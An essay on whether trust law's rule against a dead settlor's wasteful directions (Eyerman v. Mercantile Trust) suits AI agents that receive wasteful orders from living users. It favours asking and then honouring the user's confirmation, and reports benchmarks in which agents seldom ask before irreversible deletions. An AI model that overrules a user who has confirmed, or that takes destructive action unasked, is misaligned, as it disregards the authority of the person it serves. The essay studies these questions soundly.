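# Limits of the law on a dead settlor's wasteful wishes as a model for AI instructions

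## The rule against capricious directions, and what an AI instruction is

In the law of wills and trusts, a capricious direction is an order that wastes property and benefits no one, such as an order to throw money into the sea. Courts in the United States, England and Scotland have refused to enforce such orders after the death of the person who gave them, even where that person was free to waste the same property while alive. AI systems that can buy, sell and delete things now receive some wasteful orders too, but from living people. Whether the courts' rule is a good model for these systems depends on what the rule covers and what kind of thing an AI instruction is.

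### Trusts, wills and the rule

In a trust, the settlor provides property and sets the terms, and the trustee holds legal title to the property and manages it under those terms for the beneficiary. For example, if a woman leaves $200,000 to a bank to invest for her grandson and pay to him when he turns twenty-five, she is the settlor, the bank is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary.

She can set this up in her will or while she is alive, and the timing affects whom the trustee owes duties to. In *Burn the Rembrandt?*, the Yale trust scholar Langbein points out that under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted, a trustee owes his duties only to the settlor while she is alive, competent and able to revoke the trust. The other beneficiaries have no claim on the trustee until she dies or gives up the power to revoke.

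A person making a will can also give orders without creating a trust, such as "Sell the car and give the money to my nephew." These orders go to the executor, who collects the dead owner's property, pays the debts and distributes what is left. An executor is in much the same position as a trustee, since each carries out a dead person's wishes using property that he may not simply enjoy as his own.

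American law defers by default to a settlor's wishes. Most of trust law consists of default rules, which a settlor can replace with his own terms. The rule against capricious purposes is one of the exceptions, a mandatory rule that he cannot override. The standard examples come from § 47 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that Langbein ranks among the two most authoritative sources on American trusts. The Restatement lists as capricious any term that directs someone to throw money into the sea, sow a field with salt, board up a house and leave it empty, or keep a wasteful activity going. Its stated reason is that such terms divert property from the beneficiaries.

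The same Restatement and the Uniform Trust Code also state the rule positively, requiring that a trust and its terms be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. This benefit-the-beneficiaries rule covers more than cases like the salted fields. Langbein would use it against a settlor who insists on an investment policy that demonstrably harms the beneficiaries.

Not all state legislatures have kept the sentence. The Missouri Revised Statutes, under *Trust purposes* (2017), contain it word for word, with effect from January 2005, and so do the Minnesota Statutes, under *Trust Purposes* (2025). New Hampshire's legislature added a qualifier. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Trust Purposes*, the terms must benefit the beneficiaries "as their interests are defined under the terms of the trust". On a natural reading, this leaves much of the question to the settlor, who wrote the terms. Florida's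 legislature deleted the sentence in 2018, according to the law firm PTM Trust and Estate Law, and left only the requirement that a trust's purposes be lawful, possible to achieve and not contrary to public policy. The modern rule is therefore less settled than the examples in § 47 suggest. Hardly anyone defends throwing the money into the sea, but people still disagree about how far a settlor may decide for himself what counts as a benefit.

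### *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.*

Cases on outright destruction are rare, and the best known American one is *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975). Louise Woodruff Johnston, who died in January 1973, owned a house at 4 Kingsbury Place, on a private street in St. Louis. Since 1902 a common set of covenants (promises about the use of land that pass to each new owner) had bound the street's owners. In her will, Johnston directed her executor to demolish the house, sell the land, and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. Neighbouring owners and the street's trustees sued to stop the demolition. They lost at trial, but the Missouri Court of Appeals ruled in their favour by two judges to one.

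No one contradicted the financial evidence. House and land together were worth $40,000. The empty lot would bring at most $5,000 and the wrecking crew would cost $4,350, leaving the estate with $650, a loss of $39,350. Adjoining property would lose an estimated $10,000 in value, and other homes nearby would have corresponding losses. One witness compared the street without number 4 to a mouth missing a front tooth. A new house of similar size and quality would cost close to $200,000 to build.

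The majority found nobody who would benefit from the order. The neighbours, the city and the heirs would all lose, Johnston would gain nothing, and neither the will nor the record contained a reason for it. The two judges held that letting the executor carry it out would violate Missouri's public policy, meaning that a court should refuse to help because of the harm to society, even if no statute forbids the act.

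They drew on the previous Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, which has a sharper version of the sea example. A leaves B $1,000 in trust to throw into the sea, and if B throws it in, B is liable to A's estate for the money. B is liable even though he did exactly as he was told, so anyone who takes the rule as a model for AI systems is adopting a duty to refuse, which is much stronger than permission to refuse.

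The earlier cases in the opinion vary in how strongly they support the rule. An English court in 1882 struck down an order to brick up a house for twenty years, and a Scottish court in 1915 refused to let a woman's estate pay for eleven family statues in a tower closed to the public. A 1903 Minnesota case about an order to destroy money is weaker support than the literature suggests. Langbein lists it as voiding the order, but in the passage the Missouri judges quoted, the Minnesota court only assumed for the purpose of its decision that the order was void.

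Langbein also misclassifies *Eyerman*. In a footnote he puts it among decisions that rest on other grounds, "such as nuisance or enforcement of a restrictive covenant". The neighbours did argue that the demolition would be a nuisance (a wrongful interference with their use of their own land) and would breach the street's covenants. But the majority decided the case on public policy and expressly did not reach those arguments, remarking only that they "may have merit". Johnston's death was part of the court's reason for its decision, whereas nuisance law and covenants also bind living owners. Had the case been decided on those grounds, she would have lost even if she had tried to demolish the house herself in 1972.

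Even so, *Eyerman* is an impure example of the rule, because the neighbours who sued had money at stake, whereas no neighbour loses anything when a trustee throws $1,000 into the sea. The majority condemned waste in cases where it directly affects "important interests of other members of that society".

Judge Clemens dissented sharply. He wrote that Johnston had the right to raze her house while she lived, and he found nothing that took away her right to order it done after her death. The majority claimed to be protecting the beneficiaries from a loss, but they had never objected to the demolition. The majority also spoke for the city's interests, though the city was not a party. The city's landmarks commission had declared the street a landmark only after Johnston died, when residents who had apparently learned of the demolition applied for it. The street already had one vacant lot, which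 was well kept. He thought judges should find public policy in constitutions, statutes and earlier decisions, and that the majority had made up its own.

Clemens's best point is about her motives. The majority called the order capricious, senseless and eccentric, and he answered that the record was "utterly silent" on why she gave it. The majority agreed that the papers gave no reason but inferred that she had none, while Clemens inferred only that nobody knew. Because she was dead, nobody could find out whether she had a reason that would have satisfied everyone in the courtroom, a bad one, or none.

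### Instructions to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, deleting or sending. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. A chatbot's foolish advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent with access to a bank account can act at once. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

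The eggs were a mistake: the agent did something its user had not wanted. Most writing about AI agents and the law worries about mistakes of that sort, or about users who set out to harm other people. A wasteful instruction is a different problem, because the agent may understand the order perfectly and the trouble lies in the order. Consider three:

- A user tells an AI agent to delete the only copy of a manuscript he has written.
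- A user tells an AI agent to spend $1,000 of his money on something useless.
- A user tells an AI agent to sell all his savings, which he holds in investments, at a loss.

All three instructions appear lawful and concern the user's own property, but they differ in important ways. No one can buy back a deleted manuscript. The $1,000 leaves the user's account but goes to a seller, so it isn't lost the way money thrown into the sea is. Selling at a loss may not be wasteful if the user has good reason to expect the price to fall further.

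An AI system takes instructions from a provider, an operator and a user. The provider is the company that trains the model and usually runs it, the operator is the business that offers the system to users, and the user gives it the task. Suppose a brokerage offers its customers an AI agent. The provider has trained the model to refuse to help with fraud, the brokerage has restricted it to trades in the customer's own account, and the customer types "sell everything". What the agent does next depends on all three. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues distinguish four parties, namely trainers, hosts, developers and users, and stress that users can neither see nor change most of what the others have put in.

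A settlor, by contrast, sets the terms of his trust himself, in a document that a court can read. In the three examples, the user gives the order, and the provider and operator own none of the property. They matter because they could build into the AI a rule about wasteful orders, including one copied from trust law.

### Neither trustee nor legal agent

None of this law applies directly to an AI system. A trustee is a person who holds title to property for someone else's benefit, but the agent in the three examples doesn't hold title to anything. The manuscript, the $1,000 and the savings belong to the user until they are deleted, spent or sold.

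The law of agency looks like a closer fit because it deals with living people who delegate, but it requires both parties to be persons. The principal gives instructions, and the legal agent must consent to act for him under his control. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, incapable of being principals or agents. Kolt reports this as the apparent consensus, but notes that the drafters wrote "at present" and that several scholars disagree.

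There are practical reasons not to treat AI agents as legal persons. A legal agent who betrays his principal can lose money, reputation and sometimes his liberty, whereas an AI agent, as Cheong and colleagues observe, has none of these to lose. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, fear that treating software as a person would let the companies behind it escape responsibility. An Air Canada case illustrates the risk. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. When he claimed it, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law can guide the design of AI agents "only by analogy", and the same must be true of trust law, which is less closely related to AI agents.

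No court will hold an AI system liable to its user's estate under § 47. The rule is therefore a useful model for AI instructions only if the reasons that justify refusing Johnston's order also justify refusing the novelist's.

In an ordinary trust under a will, the settlor, the trustee and the beneficiary are different people, and the settlor is dead. In the three AI examples, the user is both settlor and beneficiary, and he is alive and present. This weakens the case for an AI agent to refuse his wasteful order as a trustee must refuse to throw the money into the sea. The agent can ask him what he means, which nobody could do with Johnston. He usually bears the loss himself, whereas hers would have fallen on her heirs and neighbours. He also often has a right to waste what he owns. Clemens thought Johnston had that right until she died, and even the majority, in explaining why her order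 failed, noted that this was "not a living person who seeks to exercise a right".

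## Why courts refuse a dead owner's wasteful direction

The owner of a Rembrandt may destroy it, but he may not put it in a trust and order the trustees to destroy it. Gareth Jones, a Cambridge law professor, gave this example in 1977, and Langbein took the title of his essay from it. The world loses the same painting either way, so that loss cannot explain why courts would stop the trustees but not the owner. Judges and scholars have offered six explanations. Some depend on the owner being dead, which makes them a poor basis for a rule about living users.

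### Nothing left to lose

People seldom wreck what they own, because they would be poorer for it. The majority in *Eyerman* relied on this, quoting § 124 of the 1959 Restatement of Trusts. Under that section, self-interest ordinarily keeps an owner from dealing capriciously with his property, but it does not restrain an executor or trustee who has no personal stake in it. Self-interest also fails to restrain an owner whose order takes effect only after her death, because she will not bear the loss. Strahilevitz, in *The Right To Destroy*, finds the same reasoning in a leading casebook on wills and a 1977 New York decision.

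Strahilevitz disagrees. Johnston could have sold a remainder, which is the right to take over her house at her death, and been paid immediately while she went on living there. She gave up that money by keeping full ownership so that the house could be demolished. Older owners give up more, because buyers pay more when they expect a shorter wait. Strahilevitz suggests that an elderly owner might give up 75 percent of the property's value, which would be $30,000 for Johnston's $40,000 property.

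One reply is that the clause takes nothing from her while she lives, since she can revoke a will whenever she likes. Strahilevitz answers that she doesn't know when she will die, and that she may get bad legal advice or lose the capacity to change the will before then. He compares her to someone who lights a bomb without knowing how long the fuse is.

This shows that a destructive clause costs the owner money, but that restrains only owners who notice the cost. Strahilevitz concedes that some owners don't know they could sell a remainder, that others underestimate its value, and that the very rich may not care. Few people were making such sales when he wrote. Between 1989 and 1999, lenders sold only a little over 32,000 reverse mortgages, which pay an elderly owner now against the later sale of her house. An owner who leaves her house to a nephew usually hasn't considered selling the remainder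 either. In practice, she chooses between leaving him the house and having it demolished, and if she has it demolished, he bears the loss. The judges' point about self-interest therefore holds for most wills, though not for all.

### Second thoughts and social pressure

A living owner can change his mind. Suppose a man's will orders his executor to demolish a barn because it is about to collapse, and after his death a neighbour offers to repair it for free. Had he lived, he would probably have accepted. The judge and scholar Richard Posner worries about unforeseen events like this after an owner's death. Comment i to § 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts similarly contrasts an owner who can still respond to persuasion and events with the "rigor mortis" of dead-hand control, the control that dead owners keep through wills and trusts.

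The dead owner's inability to reconsider doesn't fully explain why courts refuse wasteful directions, because it applies to every clause of every will. A man who leaves his house to a nephew can't reconsider when the nephew turns out to be a thief, yet the executor must still hand over the house. The reason has more force against an order to demolish the house, because a bad gift at least leaves it standing. Strahilevitz adds that the owner's death makes it harder for a court to refuse her order fairly, since she can't correct a judge who misunderstands it.

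Adam Hirsch and William Wang, two law professors, point to the social consequences of eccentricity. A man who burns a family treasure must live afterwards with relatives who resent him, and this may stop him. A man who orders the burning in his will does not have to face them. Robert Sitkoff, another trust scholar, made a related point in a 2003 letter to Langbein. If the owner never burned his Rembrandt while he could, perhaps he was never sure that he wanted to. If the law lets him burn it only during his lifetime, he has to bear the loss himself and so prove that he means it.

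These arguments assume that other people find out in time, that the owner cares what they think, and that they want the property saved. Strahilevitz doubts all three. An owner can burn a painting in private, but his heirs will see an instruction in his will to burn it. If Johnston had demolished her house while she was alive, she would have had to move away, and her neighbours could have tried to change her mind only while she waited for a demolition permit. Family pressure can even cause waste, as when relatives talk a would-be organ donor out of donating.

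Sitkoff's argument applies better to a painting than to a home. Johnston needed somewhere to live, so the fact that she didn't demolish the house earlier isn't evidence that she had doubts. Making owners act during their lives also has a drawback, because according to Strahilevitz, well-informed owners sometimes destroy things early when they know they won't be able to do it by will.

### Whose property it has become

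Langbein treats ownership as an explanation separate from the dead hand. The trustee holds legal title, but the beneficiaries have equitable title, a right they can enforce in court to have the property managed for their benefit. The settlor has given away so much that, under the traditional rule, he can't even sue to enforce the trust unless he kept some benefit for himself. Thomas Gallanis, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell, quotes an official comment to the Uniform Trust Code which likewise says that an owner may be capricious with his property until he puts it in trust for others.

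The leading American case is *Colonial Trust Co. v. Brown* (1926). The settlor left commercial real estate in trust and restricted how the trustees could develop it, which lowered its value. The Connecticut Supreme Court struck down the restrictions as "opposed to the interests of the beneficiaries". Limiting development is far less extreme than sowing a field with salt, so the ownership argument covers far more than eccentric destruction.

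One objection is that the beneficiaries own only what the settlor chose to give them, so if he could have left them nothing, he should be able to leave them a building with conditions attached. American courts do enforce many such conditions. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), an English court gave a beneficiary his money at twenty-one, although the trust delayed payment until he was twenty-five, because it held that the money was already his. Massachusetts judges rejected that approach in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), and American courts now generally enforce a condition that serves a material purpose of the trust. If equitable title amounted to full ownership, they would presumably follow the English rule.

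Langbein replies that a condition like the one in *Claflin* is for the beneficiary's benefit because it keeps him from spending the money too soon, while an order to burn his painting does him no good. A settlor who dislikes the obligations of a trust can make an outright gift instead. This seems a good answer for trusts, but it does not explain *Eyerman*. The people who stood to inherit from Johnston never objected to the demolition, and the neighbours who won had no title to her house.

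### Harm to outsiders, and what the dead can gain

The neighbours won because the demolition would have harmed them and the city. *Waste Not, Want Not*, a 2001 student note in the *Vermont Law Review*, objects that "public policy" is too subjective a ground for such decisions and makes weak precedent. Some courts have let executors destroy property, citing the owner's right to dispose of it as he pleased. When a will orders the death of a pet, publicity and public protest usually save the animal. The note also raises the question of how much of society's wealth people waste by litigating such wills.

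These complaints about a vague phrase are fair, but they have less force against a measured loss, such as the $10,000 that the neighbors stood to lose in *Eyerman*. A more serious difficulty is that the neighbors would have lost the same amount if Johnston had hired the wrecking crew while she was alive. Harm to outsiders is a reason to restrain living owners as well, so it cannot explain why the law should be stricter with the dead.

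Some judges have tried to explain the difference by the state's role in inheritance. People can leave property by will only because the state allows it, so the state may refuse to assist in waste. Strahilevitz calls this "little more than a makeweight", because the executor usually does the destroying, and a living owner who wants to demolish a house also needs a permit from the state. He finds an argument about cost much more persuasive. Lawyers and judges already handle wills, so they can catch waste there cheaply, whereas monitoring every living owner who might destroy a painting would be expensive. This argument explains where the state might usefully intervene, but not why the waste would be wrong.

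The last explanation is that the dead gain nothing from the waste, as the majority said of Johnston. *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code* (Newman, 2005) quotes an early version from Austin Scott, who wrote in 1917 that the material world is for the living.

Strahilevitz argues that courts should let a will order the destruction of property under certain conditions. He accepts that a dead person's interests generally do not count when we add up everyone's welfare, but living people care about what will happen to their graves, their reputations and their families. For example, a widow who expects to be buried with her wedding ring may value that more than any heir would value the ring.

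He is right that the stake is real, and the whole law of wills depends on it. A dead man gains no more when his nephew inherits his car than when the car is crushed. Newman also quotes the law professor Jonathan Macey, who suggests that the power to influence events after death may be a main reason people save. The fact that a dead owner gains nothing is therefore a reason for refusal only when nobody alive gains either.

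### A considered but costly wish

The case is harder than the Rembrandt when a settlor has a considered reason for an order that will leave the beneficiaries poorer. Cooper argues in *Empty Promises* (2008) that courts should respect such an order, and Langbein replied in his 2010 essay.

Langbein gives two main examples. In one, a man who worked at IBM for thirty-five years leaves his family a trust that holds only IBM shares. He forbids the trustee to sell them because the company was good to him and "You just cannot do better." In the other, a settlor leaves a small trust for his widow and orphans, who are otherwise destitute. He requires the trustee to invest all of it in shares of bankrupt Enron because he thinks the shares are undervalued.

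Langbein would strike out both orders. Holding a single company's shares carries risks specific to that company and its industry, which he estimates make up about seventy percent of the total risk of owning shares. An investor can remove most of this risk, at almost no cost, by buying shares in many companies. Nobody pays the family for bearing it. Langbein writes that "sincere belief in folly does not make folly any less foolish," so the settlor's sincerity makes no difference to him.

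Cooper judges an order by the settlor's own purposes. He imagines a rich woman who sets up a trust for her children early in 2000 and orders the trustee to hold only Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government. She knows that shares may earn more, but she wants her children to be safe and doesn't need them to be richer. Most professionals at the time would have thought her foolish, but over the next three years the stock market lost more than half its value.

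He also defends a founder who wants his family to keep the business out of pride, although selling it would earn them more. Another of his examples is a Muslim settlor who allows only investments that comply with Islamic law. That restriction excludes all but 28 of the 1,214 financial companies in one world share index.

Langbein and Cooper agree more than Langbein's reply suggests. Langbein writes that Cooper defends the IBM order, but Cooper says in a footnote that he would strike it out too. Cooper would treat the order as a mistake by a settlor who wanted to make his family as rich as possible but misunderstood how to do it. A court that changes the order therefore helps the settlor get what he wanted.

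Cooper relies on the doctrine of changed circumstances for orders that were once sensible. Pulitzer's will forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company that published *The New York World*. In 1931 a New York court let them sell in a financial emergency, because his main purpose had been to give his children a fair income.

The remaining dispute is about settlors who understand the cost of a direction and impose it anyway. Cooper's best example is the direction about Treasury bills, but Langbein's rule probably would not invalidate it, because he would strike out only manifestly harmful orders and leave settlors free to choose any investment plan within the outer limits of rationality.

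Cooper's argument is weaker for a variation on the IBM case, in which the settlor believes that the market has undervalued the shares. Cooper regards this as a logical reason for keeping them. Langbein answers that a retired employee is unlikely to know something that dozens of professional analysts have missed. The Enron settlor, whom Cooper never discusses, gave the same reason. Deferring to it would leave the widow and orphans holding the shares of a bankrupt company, but if it is only another mistake in that case, the same seems true of the IBM variation.

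Both scholars write about property the settlor has given to others, and they disagree about how much say he keeps over it. Neither proposes that a court supervise what he does with money he has kept, and Langbein writes that property an owner has not yet transferred is "his or hers alone".

### The argument from analogy

In the following step-by-step argument for building the courts' rule into an AI system, R stands for the reasons that justify that rule.

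1. Reasons R justify courts in refusing to carry out a dead owner's wasteful direction.
2. R also hold of a living user's wasteful instruction to an AI system.
3. If R hold of an instruction, an AI system should refuse it, as a court would.
4. Therefore, an AI system should refuse a living user's wasteful instruction.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 depends on which of the six reasons belong in R. Premise 3 raises the question of who should decide, since an AI system is not a court.

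| Reason for refusing | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Self-interest no longer restrains the owner | The owner's death |
| The owner cannot reconsider | The owner's death |
| The owner pays no social price and has not proved his resolve | The owner's death |
| The owner gains nothing | The owner's death |
| The property belongs in equity to the beneficiaries | Other people's ownership |
| The waste harms outsiders | Harm to other people |

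The ownership reason can apply while the settlor is alive. Langbein extends it to a settlor who has put property into an irrevocable trust, which he cannot cancel. If that settlor tells the trustee the next morning to burn the Rembrandt, the trustee must refuse. The settlor can still change his mind and has to face his family, but he no longer owns the painting. Harm to outsiders doesn't depend on death either, as the neighbours' $10,000 shows.

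The self-interest reason in § 124 is about the person who carries out the order. An AI agent resembles the executor because it loses nothing when it sells a user's savings at a bad price. But in the executor's case the owner is dead, so nobody who could have stopped the loss feels it. A living user who orders the sale of his own savings will feel the loss, even if the agent does not.

While a living user is temporarily out of reach, he can't reconsider his instructions, just as Johnston couldn't after death. But the user can change them when he returns.

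If the reasons that depend on death don't apply, refusal has to be justified by the other two, which are other people's ownership and harm to other people. Of these, only ownership explains why a trustee must not throw $1,000 into the sea, whereas in *Eyerman* the neighbours' losses mattered more. For the novelist who tells an AI agent to delete his only manuscript, premise 2 is therefore true only if somebody else owns a share of the manuscript or would be harmed by its loss.

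## Asking a user who can still answer

An AI agent that receives a puzzling order can ask the user what he means, whereas Louise Johnston was no longer alive to explain why she wanted her house demolished. Agency law is therefore more useful here than the law of wills, because it deals with principals who can answer.

### Reading an instruction by present wishes

DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes a legal agent as an extension of the principal. She contrasts agents with fiduciaries (people who owe someone else a duty of loyalty) who act as substitutes and decide for themselves what is in the other person's best interests. A trustee is usually a substitute. An agent must follow his instructions in the way he reasonably understands the principal would want when he acts, and the principal can give new instructions along the way.

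Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells his legal agent, "Buy no more horses," and a dealer then offers the agent a zebra. The word "horses" doesn't settle whether the agent should buy it. The owner won't want the zebra if he gave the order because he was short of hay, but he may be delighted with it if he gave the order because visitors were tired of horses. An agent who has worked for him for years may know which reason he had, and one who doesn't should telephone him.

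Now suppose the owner puts the same words in his will and leaves the menagerie in trust. A trustee who receives the dealer's offer can study the document, talk to people who knew the owner and apply to a court. They will all be trying to work out what he meant when he signed, but they can no longer ask him. The law of agency avoids this difficulty because a legal agent's actual authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has died.

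Interpreting an order by what the principal wants now is different from interpreting it by what is good for him. A legal agent who thinks zebras are a waste of money should still buy one if he knows that his principal wants it. An AI agent told to "sell everything" should likewise set aside its own opinion of the sale and find out whether the user means all his savings or only the shares he was discussing a minute ago.

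### A simple model of asking

An AI agent with a possibly wasteful order can obey, refuse, or ask the user and follow his answer. A rough calculation shows when each is best. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the user would not want the result on reflection.
- L is the loss if the agent carries out an order that he would not want.
- G is the loss if the agent refuses an order that he does want.
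- c is the cost of asking, including the user's time.
- e is the chance that a mistaken user still says yes.

If the agent obeys, the expected loss is pL, because harm follows only when the order was a mistake. If it refuses, the expected loss is (1−p)G. If it asks, the expected loss is c + peL, because it always incurs c and still causes the loss L when the user is mistaken and says yes anyway. This assumes that a user who wants the result will say so when asked.

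Suppose that L is $1,000, G is $200, c is $2 and e is 0.3. The expected losses are then:

| Chance of a mistake (p) | Obey | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100 | $180 | $32 |
| 0.3 | $300 | $140 | $92 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $100 | $152 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is 0.1 or 0.3, and refusing has the lowest when p is 0.5. Comparing the formulas gives the exact limits. Asking beats obeying when p is greater than c/(L(1−e)), which is about 0.003, and beats refusing when p is less than (G−c)/(eL+G), which is about 0.4. With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is between roughly 0.3 percent and 40 percent.

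The last column of the table doesn't apply to a dead settlor, because a court can only enforce the order or refuse it. On the same numbers, it should refuse whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds one in six. When the chance is between one in six and 40 percent, a court should therefore refuse a dead owner's order, while an AI agent should ask a living user. The majority in *Eyerman* also thought that Johnston gained nothing from the demolition. That amounts to setting G at zero, in which case refusal loses nothing, however likely it is that she meant what she wrote.

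The figures are invented, and an AI agent will rarely know p precisely. But the loss from asking is so much smaller than the other losses that asking remains the best choice for a wide range of guesses about p.

### Confirmation as evidence and as authority

A confirmation is the user's answer when the AI system has stated what an order will do and asked whether to go on. The calculation counts it only as evidence of what he wants. When p is 0.5, a yes lowers the chance that he is mistaken from 50 percent to about 23 percent. Obeying him would still have an expected loss of $231, against $154 for refusing, so by this calculation the system should, oddly, refuse even after he has confirmed the order.

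The result is stranger still for the novelist who wants to delete his only manuscript. Suppose the loss would be $50,000 if he regretted the deletion, the chance of regret is 2 percent before he confirms, and the other figures stay the same. Once he confirms, the chance that he really wants the deletion is over 99 percent. Yet obeying has an expected loss of about $304 and refusing one of about $199, so the agent should overrule him.

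Raising G would partly fix this, since a novelist would find it very unpleasant to have software overrule him about his own book. But the agent would still be treating the insult as one more harm to weigh and making the decision itself, even though a user's confirmation is also an exercise of his authority. When a customer asks a barber to shave his head, the barber may well check that he means all of it. If the customer says yes, the barber doesn't go on to estimate the chance of regret. The answer is some evidence that the customer will like the result, but it also settles the question, because the decision was his to make.

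The law treats consent in this second way too. According to DeMott, a principal's consent can permit conduct that would otherwise breach the legal agent's duty to him. She compares it to a person's consent to what would otherwise be an intentional wrong against him. That consent requires "willingness in fact" that the act occur, which a person can have even when he is making a mistake.

Some users will say yes by mistake and suffer a real loss, and their having had authority won't bring the manuscript back. This is a good reason to ask in a way that makes a thoughtless yes less likely, but a much weaker reason to ignore the answer, because an agent that ignores it will also overrule the far larger number of novelists who meant it.

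The user's authority has limits. He can't authorize the destruction of his neighbour's house, and his authority depends on his knowing what he is agreeing to. A legal agent who still objects after a clear answer may have to choose between complying and resigning.

### What the agent should tell the user

According to DeMott, a principal's consent excuses a legal agent's breach of duty only if the agent deals fairly with the principal and discloses the material facts that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal can reasonably expect. Carrying out a wasteful order is not a breach of loyalty, so these requirements apply here only by analogy, but they are still a good standard for how an AI agent asks the user about such an order.

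The agent should tell the user what the order will do, what the user will lose and whether anyone can undo it, rather than just asking "Are you sure?" For the manuscript, it might write: "This will permanently delete the novel. I found no other copy in your files or backups. Delete it?" Before selling the savings, it should give the expected proceeds and the loss, and add that the user can buy the investments back only for whatever they cost by then. Before making the useless $1,000 purchase, it should name the seller and say whether he gives refunds.

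*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces instructions that let a coding agent edit files and run tests freely, because the user can reverse the results, but require it to ask before deleting files, dropping database tables or sending messages. The stated reason is that pausing causes little delay, while an unwanted action can do serious harm. The user can also authorize a type of action in advance by telling the agent to work more independently, and it may then go ahead without asking.

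American law already gives sellers a reason to ask buyers to confirm their orders. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, covers errors in electronic transactions. Suppose a shopper wants 100 light bulbs from an online shop and types 1,000. Under Arizona's version, published by the Arizona State Legislature as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, he may avoid the effect of his error if the shop's software gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct it. He must notify the shop promptly once he learns of the error, take reasonable steps to return the bulbs, and not have used them. The shop can't remove this right by contract.

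A screen that shows "1,000 bulbs" and asks him to approve the order would normally give him enough opportunity to correct an error. If he approves, he can no longer use § 10 to undo the order, although the ordinary law of mistake might still let him. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) goes further and suggests that a customer who could have corrected an error and chose not to has arguably adopted the transaction as final. His answer then counts as a decision, regardless of what it shows about his wishes.

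It is less clear how far § 10 helps people whose AI agents make the mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as letting people avoid purchases by AI shopping agents that gave them no chance to correct an error. The text is narrower and covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with another person's electronic agent. That includes a shopper's typing error but not a mistaken purchase by his own software. Even on the broad reading, § 10 protects only people who made an error. It would not help a shopper who deliberately bought 1,000 useless bulbs, so it supports asking him about the order but not refusing it.

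### Second questions and automatic approval

A second question is justified when the user's first answer doesn't cover what the agent is about to do. The savings may have fallen sharply in value since the user agreed to sell, or the agent may discover that the "old draft" he agreed to delete is the only copy. Sometimes the agent needs to ask again because its first question was unclear. If it asks "Should I delete the draft now or after you have printed it?" and the user answers "yes", it still doesn't know when to delete the draft.

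*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this by replying "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever an AI agent ended a simulated task with a question. The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing. Holding back was reasonable in those cases, because a plain yes didn't answer the question of when to act.

Asking the same question again because the agent dislikes the answer is different, since a user who misread the question once will probably misread it again. With p at 0.1, a user who has said yes has about a 3 percent chance of being mistaken, and obeying him has an expected loss of about $32. A second question would cut this to $12 if his second answer were independent of his first, but would raise it slightly, to about $33, if a user who was mistaken the first time has a 95 percent chance of repeating his yes.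 The user would also learn from being asked again that his first answer didn't count.

Frequent questions also make each answer less reliable. Most people who see cookie banners on every website stop reading them, and a user who approves forty harmless actions in a morning is likely to approve the next one without reading it. In the calculation, e therefore rises with the number of prompts.

Suppose an agent asks about a hundred routine orders, each with a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake and the same $1,000 at stake. Each question saves ten cents compared with obeying, or $10 in total. If the user gets into the habit of approving everything after a hundred prompts, e might rise from 0.3 to 0.9. On the next serious order, with p at 0.1, the expected loss from asking would then be $92 instead of $32, so the agent would have saved the user $10 but added $60 to his expected loss on that order.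 *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegating work to AI agents, lists both asking too much and asking too little as failures.

### Do AI agents ask?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI agents often fail to ask when they should. Pochampally gave ten AI models 156 short scenarios, five times each. Each scenario contained an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that were meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks the AI to clean up generated files in his Downloads folder. The proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where he can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

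The models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by between 17 and 63 percentage points depending on the model. The exact sizes are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility or stakes also changed something else.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5 percent to 4.2 percent, although it could have asked in every task. The results don't show why the models asked less, because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, for example, nobody showed the model a proposed action or mentioned permission. But the results do show that a model's cautious answer on a questionnaire is poor evidence that it will be cautious with a user's files.

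The three models that Pochampally tested did much better when a written policy stated which actions needed approval. They made the right decision at least 97 percent of the time, though the cases were simple and invented. Still, an operator who wants its agent to ask before every permanent deletion would be wise to state that as a rule rather than rely on the agent's judgement.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a small change in the other means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. No model passed more than 53.3 percent of either the pairs with ambiguous instructions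 or the pairs with high stakes.

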